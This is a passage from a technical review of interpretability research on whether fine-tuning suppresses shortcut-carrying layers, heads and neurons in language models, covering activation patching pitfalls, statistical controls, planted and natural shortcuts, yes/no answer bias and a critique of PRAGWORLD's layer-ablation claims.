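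Compensation is one example of how the effect of patching a component depends on other components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a patching effect includes interactions with the states of other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and the patched output. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that patching a single head can't in general predict what would happen after a change elsewhere in the circuit. Fine-tuning makes many such changes at once, so an effect measured in the starting model has to be measured again in the fine-tuned one.

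### Patches and edits that succeed for the wrong reason

A patch can produce the expected answer through a route that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these routes hidden pathways, which are inactive on ordinary inputs until an intervention switches them on. To test how well researchers can detect them, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

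Measuring how far the patched state lies from the states the model produces on ordinary text can fail to identify false successes. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen got better results by holding neurons in later layers within the range they show on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

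In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. The share was about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, when an optimiser searched for an effective intervention without using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Cross-model patching involves no such search, but it gives the recipient a state it might never produce itself, so the check on later neurons is useful there too.

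An optimiser has similar freedom when it edits a model. Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following earlier work, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output and selected the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure often had no noticeable effect at 16 random heads, which seemed to show that the selected heads were special.

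Wang and Veitch then looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers, much as in preference tuning, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The best edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the edits matched full fine-tuning, and the classifiers had not done well on any of those five heads.

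A successful edit shows that a location can control a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) cautions that such edits don't show whether the location is necessary or the best place to intervene. A researcher may remove a shortcut by training a head that never carried it. Repeating the training at random heads would show how much the choice of head matters.

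Fine-tuning could place a correction in a head that had nothing to do with the shortcut. Copying that head's output into the starting model would then transfer the correction, just as it would if fine-tuning had suppressed a head that carried the shortcut. Ablating the head in the starting model distinguishes the two cases, because the margin on conflict items rises only if the head carried the shortcut.

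### When the top answer and the distribution disagree

The choice of score can make a component look important when it has little effect. The 2026 paper *Ghost Heads Across Training* followed the language model OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, a middle stage of training and reinforcement learning. It scored patches on arithmetic and mathematics problems both by whether they restored the model's top answer and by how much they changed the whole distribution over possible answers. The two scores agreed for most components, but some attention heads, which the paper calls ghost heads, strongly restored the top answer while barely affecting the distribution.

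A near tie could produce this result. If a model gives B a probability of 50.5% and C a probability of 49.5%, moving one percentage point from B to C changes the top answer, but the same shift would not change it if B had 70%.

In three model families, ghost heads peaked when the training objective changed and then declined within each phase, except that reinforcement learning didn't bring them back. Fine-tuning usually changes the objective, so comparisons early in a run are especially likely to make a near tie look like a component that matters. Reporting the margin and the whole distribution guards against this, although a score expressed as a fraction can still mislead if the patch also changes the denominator.

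### Different circuits for the same computation

If researchers extract one circuit before fine-tuning and a different one afterwards, the difference may look like rerouting. But Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits extracted from a single model can differ this much. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text, varying how common the tokens were and running each extraction three times.

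The circuits differed between groups of tokens and even between repeated runs on the same group, but connections found with one group also worked for the others. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The extraction method deletes connections one at a time, and when two can do the same job, a small difference in the data can determine which one remains. The tests did detect real differences, in function as well as structure, between circuits in six small transformers trained to use separate components for two rules.

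The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the extraction method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* defines overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits extracted by two different methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits extracted by one of those methods for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A difference between the two models' circuits is therefore evidence of rerouting only if it is larger than the difference between repeated extractions from one model. Researchers should also test whether each model's circuit works in the other model.

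### Chance

Suppose a researcher zeroes a layer and tests the model on 500 questions. Thirty wrong answers become right and 20 right answers become wrong, so accuracy rises by 2 points. If the ablation only shuffled answers at random, each of the 50 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. An exact paired test (McNemar's test) gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 in either direction:

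p = 2 × P(at least 30 heads in 50 tosses) ≈ 0.20

A result like this would occur by chance about one time in five. With 50 changed answers, p falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 33 to 17, a gain of 3.2 points.

Testing every layer makes false positives more likely. In a model with 32 layers, an average of 1.6 layers would pass a threshold of 0.05 even if none had a real effect. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 80%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0016. A layer would then need a split of 37 to 13, or a gain of 4.8 points. Another option is to choose the best layer on one set of questions and test it on a second set. Its gain will usually be smaller on the second set, because choosing the best result favours layers whose first result was raised by chance.

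A significant effect in one model and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the models differ. Suppose zeroing the layer gives a split of 33 to 17 in the starting model (a gain of 16 questions, p ≈ 0.03) and 30 to 20 in the fine-tuned model (a gain of 10, p ≈ 0.20). The gains differ by only 6 questions, and the standard error of that difference is about 10 questions if the changes in the two models are independent. To compare the models, the researcher has to test the difference itself, for example by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating both gains.

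### Controls for a claim about suppression or rerouting

- Test both models on the same conflict items and on matched questions without the cue, and use the same prompt format, since the format alone can change the answers.
- Report the margin, the logits of both answers and the change in the whole distribution as well as accuracy.
- Take replacement outputs from matched prompts, repeat the test with a second kind of ablation, and hold the final rescaling fixed.
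- Compare the result with ablating random components of the same number and type, and check the effect on unrelated questions.
- Ablate the shortcut component in both models, alone and together with likely backups.
- Patch in both directions, and check that later neurons stay within their usual range.
- Repeat any circuit extraction several times within each model, and repeat any trained edit at random locations.
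- Choose components on one set of questions and test them on another, correct for the number of tests, and test the difference between the models directly.

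## Are shortcuts carried by identifiable layers, heads or neurons?

Fine-tuning can suppress a shortcut component only if one exists. In the mistaken-user example, a single head carried the whole shortcut, but a real shortcut may involve many components, which can be arranged in two ways. In a chain, each component does a different step, such as recognising the cue or using it to make an answer more likely, so disabling any one of them breaks the shortcut. With redundancy, several components do the same step, so the shortcut still works if one is disabled. Experiments have found both arrangements, sometimes within a single shortcut.

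### From the cue to the answer

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find which components carried the shortcut in the GPT-2 film-review classifier in which they had planted actors' names. They compared positive reviews containing the name associated with negative reviews against the same reviews containing a neutral name. The largest direct effects on the answer came from attention heads in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers, above all head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, counting layers from zero). This head attended more to the planted name than to neutral names, and its output favoured "negative" more strongly. No MLP block had much direct effect, but several affected the input to the late heads, especially the block in the first layer. The researchers conclude that early MLP blocks retrieve features of the name, and that the late heads, which they call label heads, use these features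 to shift the prediction towards a label.

They then tested how much of the shortcut this path carries. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with neutral names and 63.5% with the planted name. Patching the path's activations from the planted-name run into the neutral-name run lowered accuracy to 72.1%, accounting for 57% of the full drop. On negative reviews, where the planted name helps, the path reproduced 69% of the gain. The rest of the effect must come through other paths.

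Ablating the label heads reduced the average accuracy drop caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. After ablation, the planted negative name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than 1 point, but the planted positive name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points, down from 41.

In Laya, the model that scores answer options, the information behind the name shortcut also moves from one set of tokens to another. Laya places a marker token in front of each option and computes the option's score from the marker's final state, so a name can affect the score only through the marker. Khan and colleagues took the version fine-tuned on plain questions, ran it with ordinary names and with misplaced names, and copied states from the first run into the second. On two of the four sets of options,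 copying the states at the name tokens restored about 90% of the margin at layer 15, but only 17% at layer 20 and nothing at layer 24. Copying the marker states restored less than 5% before layer 13 and 90% at layer 16. Information about the names therefore reaches the markers mostly between layers 13 and 19, after which the states at the name tokens have little or no effect.

To test this, the researchers blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17. On a sample of 320 conflict items, this reduced how often the model followed the misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%. The model followed the misplaced name almost as often as before, with a change of less than 6 percentage points, when the researchers instead blocked the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options in any window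 of four layers.

A different approach is to ask which layers learn the cue during training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, did this for image classifiers. These are not language models, and three of the four architectures are not transformers, so the exact locations don't carry over. In one experiment, a handwritten digit appears in the corner of each picture. In the skewed training set, the digit matches the picture's class about 127 times out of 128, while in the clean set it is random. The researchers divide each network into six blocks, train some blocks on skewed pictures and the others on clean ones, and test on clean pictures. Two measures separate the learning of the cue from the loss of the core feature, which is the one that should decide the answer:

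encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(early blocks clean, later blocks skewed)

forgetting = error(early blocks skewed, later blocks clean) − error(all blocks clean)

Encoding is high if training the early blocks on clean pictures protects the network even when the later blocks are trained on skewed ones. Skewed training must then have made the early blocks supply the cue. Forgetting is high if the network still does badly after the later blocks are trained on clean pictures, because the early blocks no longer supply the core feature in a usable form.

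ResNet-18, a standard image network, had an error of 25.3% after skewed training and 4.3% after clean training, a gap of 21 points. The first four blocks accounted for 85% of this gap in encoding, but the first five accounted for only 24% in forgetting. Training just the final layer on clean pictures would therefore close the other 76%. Across all four architectures and three kinds of shortcut, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of forgetting when the shortcut was common in training.

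Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that early layers encode the cue and late layers forget the core feature. But if a new final layer can recover most of the accuracy, its input must still contain the core feature, and the network has mostly stopped using the feature rather than lost it. Which layers encode the cue also depends on the shortcut. In a vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding when the cue was a digit. When the cue was a person's gender and the task was to classify hair colour, the fifth block accounted for 59% to 65% in all four architectures.

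### How many components share the work?

GPT-2 has few label heads, but the shortcut can be in different heads after different training runs. When Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the analysis with other names, head 11.2 was again among the top three. When they kept the original names but varied how often the names appeared in training, other heads in the last few layers ranked highest. Researchers therefore have to find the heads again in each model instead of relying on a published list.

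Eshuijs and colleagues also report that a shortcut appearing in 1% of training reviews had a compact circuit, while rarer shortcuts involved more components. They suggest that components become dedicated to a cue that appears often in training. The evidence for the rarest shortcuts is weak. At the two lowest frequencies, inserting the positive name into negative reviews did not lower the accuracy of the models they patched, so those models may have barely learned the shortcut.

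The most concentrated case involves a drop in confidence rather than a wrong answer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct physics problems containing an irrelevant number. For example, one problem has an answer of 6.928 newton-metres and also mentions an unrelated torque of 6.9. Changing such a number can lower the probability the model assigns to the right answer. In 20 groups of problems where this drop was large, disabling four attention heads in layer 16 removed it, and one of the four accounted for almost all of the effect. The average recovery was 187% of the drop because the intervention overshot in some groups. With each group capped at 100%, the average was 97%. Random changes of the same size recovered 2%. The irrelevant number isn't a shortcut in the strict sense, since nothing suggests that it ever predicted the answer. The heads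 also accounted for little of the effect of one of the other two kinds of irrelevant detail.

Laya's name shortcut is much more redundant, since several layers read the name. Blocking name reading in layer 16 alone lowered name-following by 41.2 points, the largest effect of any single layer. The reduction was about 51 points for the best four-layer windows and 63 points for all 28 layers.

Name-following is spread even more widely across heads. Khan and colleagues ablated each of Laya's 448 heads in turn, and the largest effect on name-following was 8.8 points, or 7 of the 80 test items. The ten strongest heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect of all heads that favoured the name. The researchers had predicted in writing beforehand that name reading would happen in the first third of the network and that the top ten heads would account for at least half of the effect, but both predictions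 were wrong.

The table compares interventions on 160 conflict items from two sets of options that the researchers had not used to choose the heads or layers. Accuracy is measured on ordinary questions from all four sets.

| Intervention in Laya | Follows misplaced name | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Block name reading in layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
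| Block name reading in all layers | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Ablate the 10 strongest name heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Ablate the 40 strongest name heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Ablate the 80 strongest name heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Ablate 80 random heads | 66.8% | 85.2% |

Ablating enough heads weakens the shortcut, but it ruins the model before the shortcut is gone, because those heads also have other functions. Blocking the attention from markers to names interrupts only one of these functions. So the shortcut in Laya can be localized to the attention from markers to names in a band of layers, but not to a set of heads. Attention patterns wouldn't have identified the important heads, since the correlation between a head's attention to the name and the effect of ablating it was 0.01.

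Neurons are a finer unit than heads. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on data that included half the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They treat the resulting inflated score as a shortcut, though memorising test questions fits the term more loosely than relying on a misleading cue. After training on each of these questions five times, the model scored 80.0%, compared with 18.5% for the base model. When the researchers replaced the activations of about 5,000 neurons, roughly 1.4% of the total, with those of the base model, the score fell to 30.2%. The same replacement changed the score of a model fine-tuned only on general instructions from 20.2% to 21.5%. It also lowered the score of a model fine-tuned on GSM8K's separate training questions from 35.0% to 28.5%, so it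 may remove some legitimately learned ability along with the memorised answers.

A small fraction of neurons can therefore control the inflated score, but Zhu and colleagues chose these neurons partly for that effect, so the shortcut may not normally be located in them. The "sparse set" also contains 5,000 neurons, which is too many to inspect by hand.

If removing a component doesn't remove a shortcut, that doesn't prove other components also carry it. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a chest X-ray classifier and identified three heads that seemed to respond to annotations on the images. Removing all three changed predictions on normal images at least as often as on annotated ones. The paper concludes that many other components also encode the annotations, but the result would be the same if the three heads had never carried the shortcut. Laya provides positive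 evidence of redundancy, because blocking a whole pathway removes an effect that no single head accounts for.

The compact cases come from a planted name and from problems selected because the model responded strongly to one kind of distractor, while Laya's more diffuse shortcut already existed in the released model. This could mean natural shortcuts tend to be more redundant. But the studies also differ in model, task and intervention, so a direct comparison would need to test both kinds of cue in the same model.

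### Competing pathways in the same layers

A band of layers that carries a shortcut may also contain computation that counteracts it. In Laya, the markers read descriptions in much the same layers as names, and blocking description reading in layers 14 to 17 raised name-following from 66.9% to 86.2%. The heads that work against the name are strongest in layers 16, 17 and 8. Ablating the ten heads that ranked lowest for favouring the name raised name-following on the items in the table from 75.0% to 82.5%.

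Ablating all 16 heads of a layer had its largest effect in layer 12, where name-following fell from 66.9% to 54.7%. Layer 16 wasn't among the six layers where the fall reached 5 points, although blocking name reading in that layer alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points. This is probably because layer 16 contains strong heads both for and against the shortcut, so ablating the whole layer removes much of the shortcut and much of its competition. A search by whole layers would therefore pick layer 12 as the shortcut layer, even though a search by connections would pick layer 16.

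Language models also handle negation with competing pathways. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six base models of about 7 billion parameters on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The association between "amphibian" and "frog" is a natural shortcut that gives the right answer only when the prompt contains no negation. The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the non-negated prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding "not" still shifted their preference toward the right answer at least 95% of the time, so the models did process the negation, but often too weakly to change which answer they preferred.

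The researchers then restricted attention in the later layers while leaving the MLP blocks active. From a chosen layer onwards, the last token could attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no useful information. This restriction improved accuracy on negated prompts in all six models.

| Model | Negated prompts, normal | Negated prompts, late attention blocked | Blocking starts at layer |
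|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they report results on, so the gains are somewhat optimistic. Attention from that layer onward improved accuracy only on non-negated prompts, where the association is correct, and blocking it reduced accuracy on those prompts only slightly. Late attention may push the model towards the associated word whether or not the prompt contains "not". Removing this push would change few answers on non-negated prompts because the right answer already leads by a wide margin. With blocking, the models still fail on about a third of negated prompts, so late attention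 can't be the whole problem.

Blocking attention in narrower windows of layers separates the two pathways in Llama-3.1. Blocking it around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, because attention there passes on a representation of the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Blocking it around layer 17 improved accuracy, and blocking it in much later layers made little difference. The useful and harmful layers are only about three apart, so a wide window could easily cover both.

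The type of component also matters. Llama-3.1 reached only 53.6% on negated prompts when the researchers skipped the late layers entirely and read the answer from an intermediate state, compared with 67.8% when they blocked attention alone. This may be partly because late MLP blocks turn the negated concept into the right word. If so, the late layers contain both the shortcut and a step that the correct answer needs.

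This affects any comparison of whole layers before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a layer contains a shortcut head that pushes 2 points towards the wrong answer and another head that pushes 1.5 points towards the right one. Ablating the layer raises the margin by 0.5, so the layer looks harmful. If fine-tuning doubles the second head's push to 3, ablating the layer lowers the margin by 1, so the layer looks helpful. Fine-tuning then appears to have suppressed the shortcut head, when it only strengthened the other head.

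### Can fine-tuning remove a "shortcut layer"?

When several components carry a shortcut redundantly, fine-tuning can completely disable one of them and leave much of the shortcut in place. Suppose that training stopped name reading in Laya's layer 16 and changed nothing else. Comparing that layer before and after training would show that it no longer contributed to the shortcut. But the model would still follow the misplaced name on about 26% of conflict items, as it did in the experiment that blocked name reading in this layer.

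Redundancy can also make an existing shortcut component look new. In the mistaken-user model, with core evidence of 1, suppose that two heads each detect the user's B, and that later components push 2 points towards B if either does. Ablating one head leaves the margin at −1, so testing heads one at a time finds no shortcut head. Ablating both raises the margin to 1. If fine-tuning disables one of the heads, the model still answers B, but ablating the other head now raises the margin by 2. That head would seem to have taken over the shortcut during fine-tuning, though it works exactly as before.

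Experiments on image classifiers show that a network can also learn to use a cue through its other components when one component doesn't carry it. In ResNet-18, training only the fifth block on clean pictures, and the rest on skewed ones, closed 66% of the gap in error for the digit in the corner. For gender and hair colour, the same change closed only about 12%, so the other blocks could evidently learn to use that cue without the fifth. Unlike an ablation, this experiment lets the rest of the network adapt during training, as it would in fine-tuning.

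Khan and colleagues tested where fine-tuning puts a correction by copying layers from the version of Laya trained on altered names into the version trained on plain questions. The plain-question version followed the misplaced name on 75.0% of the 160 items. Copying the first 14 layers lowered this to 35.0%, copying the last 14 to 35.6%, and copying all of them to 14.4%, so each half alone produced about two-thirds of the full improvement. In a second pair of models, trained without two of the sets of options, the halves produced 21% and 45% of the improvement, which add up to less than the whole. The researchers caution that these shares don't locate the correction, because each half was trained to work with the other.

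Name reading in Laya is concentrated in a few middle layers, but training reduced the model's reliance on names through changes in both halves of the network. A shortcut can therefore have an identifiable location even if fine-tuning didn't remove it there. To show that training suppressed the shortcut, a researcher would have to block the whole pathway, rather than just one layer, in the model before and after training, and find that the pathway's effect had shrunk after accounting for any change in the competing pathway.

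## Do fine-tuned models depend less on layers that lower accuracy?

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses shortcut-carrying layers. They switched off the MLP block of one layer at a time in the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The model answered more questions correctly without some of these blocks, which they took as a sign that the blocks contained spurious signals or shortcuts. After fine-tuning, switching off blocks helped less on the questions they compared, and they concluded that fine-tuning helps suppress the effect of the harmful layers. The experiment shows that the model's dependence on its layers changed, but several explanations for the change involve no shortcut.

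### The questions and the fine-tuning

The yes-or-no questions are about short conversations, many of which concern where people have left things. In one, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the other replies "he didn't". Changing the reply to "he did" can reverse the right answer to a question about the oranges. The researchers used seven kinds of small edit. Four changed negations, numbers, "all" and "some", or "and" and "or". The other three replaced one person, object or place with another, swapped two of them, or inserted a detail that defies common sense, such as a birthday cake that changes colour when someone claps.

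They wrote 500 cases by hand and produced another 2,114 with GPT-4 and simple editing programs. They then fine-tuned eight models on the synthetic cases with LoRA and tested them on the handwritten ones. Their main score, robust accuracy, counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers the original and all its edited versions correctly. The table gives scores on the handwritten cases before and after fine-tuning.

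| Model | Robust accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is "yes" | Accuracy when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 49.0% → 52.0% | 66.1% → 70.8% | 86.1% → 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% → 59.2% | 54.9% → 79.1% | 94.6% → 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% → 55.1% | 47.7% → 70.0% | 96.0% → 91.0% |

Robust accuracy rose in all eight models, by between 2 and 29 points. Phi-3.5, whose layers the researchers studied most closely, was among those that improved least. The percentages correspond to 98 groups of conversations, and Phi-3.5 got only three more of them right after fine-tuning. That net gain can't be significant in an exact paired test, because p would be 0.25 even if no group got worse. Vashistha and colleagues report no significance tests. The prompt they list for the initial tests requests an answer and an explanation, while the one for fine-tuning and later tests requests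 only a label, so part of the change may come from the prompt.

### Useful and harmful layers

If A₀ is the model's normal accuracy and Aₗ is its accuracy with the MLP block of layer l set to zero, then

- layer l is useful if Aₗ < A₀
- layer l is harmful if Aₗ > A₀

In Phi-3.5 before fine-tuning, layers 2, 9 and 16 were useful, and layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 (the last layer) were harmful. The definition sets no minimum effect size, so a layer counts as harmful if removing it produces even one extra correct answer. The researchers show the effect sizes only in a graph and don't correct for testing 32 layers, so chance may account for some of the labels. Layer ablation gives firmer results when the effects are large. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers from base models and from versions trained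 further in several ways. Removing the most important layers lowered accuracy on mathematics by up to 80%, and the same layers mattered in every version. That result is about layers that are useful for a skill, not harmful layers.

Vashistha and colleagues compared Phi-3.5 before and after fine-tuning on two kinds of edit. Harmful layers had the most influence on questions with "and" and "or" swapped, and the least on questions with two people, objects or places swapped. After fine-tuning, ablating early layers had less effect on the "and"/"or" questions, and ablating the final layers lowered accuracy on both kinds. This comparison is the only evidence for the conclusion about ordinary fine-tuning.

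Other researchers have also found layers whose removal raises accuracy, but they have not shown that these layers contain a shortcut. *PRAGWORLD* is unusual mainly in attributing the gain to shortcuts. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (2026) reports that zeroing a single layer improved performance on several tasks in models that process images and text. *TELL-TALE* (2025) found that for many tasks, an answer read from an intermediate layer of a language model is more accurate than the final answer, and suggests that some layers may just add noise.

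The models' answers don't clearly show a shortcut either, and Vashistha and colleagues don't name a specific one. A model that said "yes" whenever "oranges" and "garage" appeared close together would give the same answer before and after most edits, so it would do much worse on edits that reverse the right answer than on edits that don't. But before fine-tuning, Phi-3.5 scored 74.1% on edits that reverse the answer and 74.4% on the others, and fine-tuning raised both scores by two or three points. Llama's accuracy rose by only 2 points on edits that reverse the answer and by 11 on the others. These scores don't rule out a cue that the edits themselves change, such as the word "all".

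### A tilt towards "no"

Before fine-tuning, all three models in the table were much better at questions whose answer is "no". Vashistha and colleagues recognise this as a preference for one answer, but don't test whether it explains why some layers lower accuracy. If an MLP block pushes towards "no" on every question, setting it to zero turns some wrong "no" answers into right "yes" answers. It also turns some right "no" answers into wrong "yes" answers, but fewer if the model was answering "no" too often. Accuracy then rises even though the block carries no information about the question.

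This tilt toward "no" is well documented. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, measure it as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no" minus accuracy on those whose correct answer is "yes". They tested four models, including the same versions of Llama and Qwen, on seven sets of questions. The tilt was generally smaller when the models chose between two written-out statements than when they answered "yes" or "no", so it comes largely from the form of the answer. The difference between the two formats was greatest on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect in English, where replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

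A simple calculation shows how much of the improvement in *PRAGWORLD* a change in tilt could explain. Assume that the evidence for the right answer varies between questions along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d, and that the model adds a fixed push of b towards "no". Then

accuracy on "yes" questions = Φ(d − b)

accuracy on "no" questions = Φ(d + b)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below t. The two published accuracies determine d and b for each model. The last column gives the accuracy the model would have with the same evidence and no tilt.

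| Model | Evidence (d) | Tilt towards "no" (b) | Accuracy with no tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.34 → 0.28 | 77.3% → 79.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.10 | 80.7% → 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 80.1% → 82.5% |

Llama's accuracy on all 500 questions rose from 72.6% to 81.4%. Removing the tilt alone would have raised it to about 80.7%, so on these assumptions Llama became hardly any better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Phi-3.5's tilt changed little, and most of its small improvement came from stronger evidence. But before fine-tuning, removing the tilt would have raised its accuracy from 75.0% to 77.3%, so a block could count as harmful merely because it pushes towards "no".

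Whether such a block is harmful also depends on the test questions. On the synthetic cases, the starting Phi-3.5 leans towards "yes" instead, with 90.7% accuracy on "yes" questions and 70.4% on "no" questions. Removing a push towards "no" should therefore raise its accuracy on the handwritten cases and lower it on the synthetic ones. Vashistha and colleagues calculate the accuracies for their layer labels over "the entire dataset" but don't specify whether that means the handwritten cases, the synthetic cases or both.

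Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) found individual components that produce this tilt. In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, they looked for attention heads that attend more to "No" than to "Yes" in an instruction to answer with one or the other. In each of four models, 74% to 80% of the 100 highest-scoring heads were the same for questions from different fields. They then fine-tuned only such heads, on questions whose right answer was "yes". On one set of questions that require several facts, the share of true answers that Llama-3-8B recognised rose from 55.5% to 68.3%, and its overall accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.7%. When it had to produce answers to the same material instead of judging them, its accuracy hardly changed (59.4% before and 59.6% after). Changing a tilt can therefore raise accuracy on yes-or-no questions without giving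 the model any new ability. The gain in accuracy can also be small. On school mathematics problems, the share of true answers that Llama recognised rose from 33.6% to 83.8%, but overall accuracy rose by less than one point.

*PRAGWORLD* ablated MLP blocks rather than attention heads, but MLP blocks can also bias a model towards a particular answer. *UniBias* (2024) looks for biased MLP blocks and heads by converting their outputs into scores for the possible answers and examining how these scores vary across inputs. Applying this method to the harmful layers of Phi-3.5 would show whether they push the model towards "no" regardless of the conversation.

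A component can also push a model away from right answers of both kinds without carrying a shortcut. Ahmad and colleagues found units that do this when a model judges whether statements are true or false. One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B lowers the combined margin on a true statement and its false counterpart by 5.7 points, although the model judges both correctly. Removing the neuron's signal would raise the margin, which could correct a wrong answer on a close question.

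### What a smaller gain from ablation means

Even if the harmful layers carry a shortcut, a smaller rise in accuracy from ablating them after fine-tuning does little to show that fine-tuning suppressed the shortcut. As the four-case example showed, the rise also shrinks when fine-tuning strengthens the evidence for the right answer and leaves the shortcut unchanged. The estimates above suggest that fine-tuning did strengthen that evidence in Phi-3.5.

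The problem would be greater if the ablation tests included the synthetic cases, because the model had trained on those. A model that answers 98% of its training questions correctly can gain at most 2 percentage points from any ablation but can lose far more. Nearly every layer would look useful in such a model, whether or not fine-tuning had changed the layers.

The results in the final layers also fit poorly with suppression. After fine-tuning, zeroing the MLP blocks in these layers lowered accuracy on both kinds of edit, whereas it would have had little effect if fine-tuning had only suppressed harmful blocks. The blocks may have acquired a new function, or useful neurons in them may have grown stronger while harmful ones stayed the same.

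Vashistha and colleagues also patched activations, but only between two conversations in the same model. Let x be the original conversation with its question, and let ŷ be the right answer to the edited version. The researchers ran the model on x, replaced the residual stream after layer l with the stream from the edited conversation (at the tokens that match), and measured the change in the probability of ŷ:

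direct effectₗ = P(ŷ | x, with the edited stream after layer l) − P(ŷ | x)

A large value means that by layer l the stream contains enough information about the edit to change the answer. Despite its name, the measure includes indirect effects, because all later layers process the patched stream.

The published results come from single examples. In one, patches up to layer 16 had little effect on the fine-tuned Phi-3.5, and the probability changed sharply at layer 17. In another, the jump came between layers 14 and 15, and in a third it came after layer 5. Llama's confidence in the edited answer rose suddenly at layer 5 and fell sharply between layers 15 and 16, both before and after fine-tuning. With so few examples, we can't tell whether fine-tuning moved the point where the edit takes effect or whether that point varies between conversations. An average over many conversations would answer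 this, but it wouldn't measure a shortcut, because the edit changes the facts of the conversation and a model should respond to those facts.

### Training with a penalty on harmful layers

Vashistha and colleagues went on to design two additions to the training loss. Harmful Layer Suppression penalises large outputs from the MLP blocks of harmful layers. Useful Layer Amplification attaches a small classifier to the MLP block of each useful layer and trains the model so that the classifier can read the right answer from the block's output. The general form of the loss is

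loss = next-token loss + α × amplification loss + β × suppression loss

suppression loss = average of ‖hₗ‖² over the harmful layers

amplification loss = average of CE(fₗ(hₗ), y) over the useful layers

Here hₗ is the output of the block in layer l, ‖hₗ‖ is its length, fₗ is the added classifier, y is the right answer, and CE is cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gives y a low probability. Both averages also run over the training examples. The researchers tested the two additions separately, with a weight of 0.001.

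| Model | Layers with suppressed output | Layers with an added classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7, 11, 13, 17, 31 | 2, 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5, 15, 19, 20 | 0, 3, 13 |

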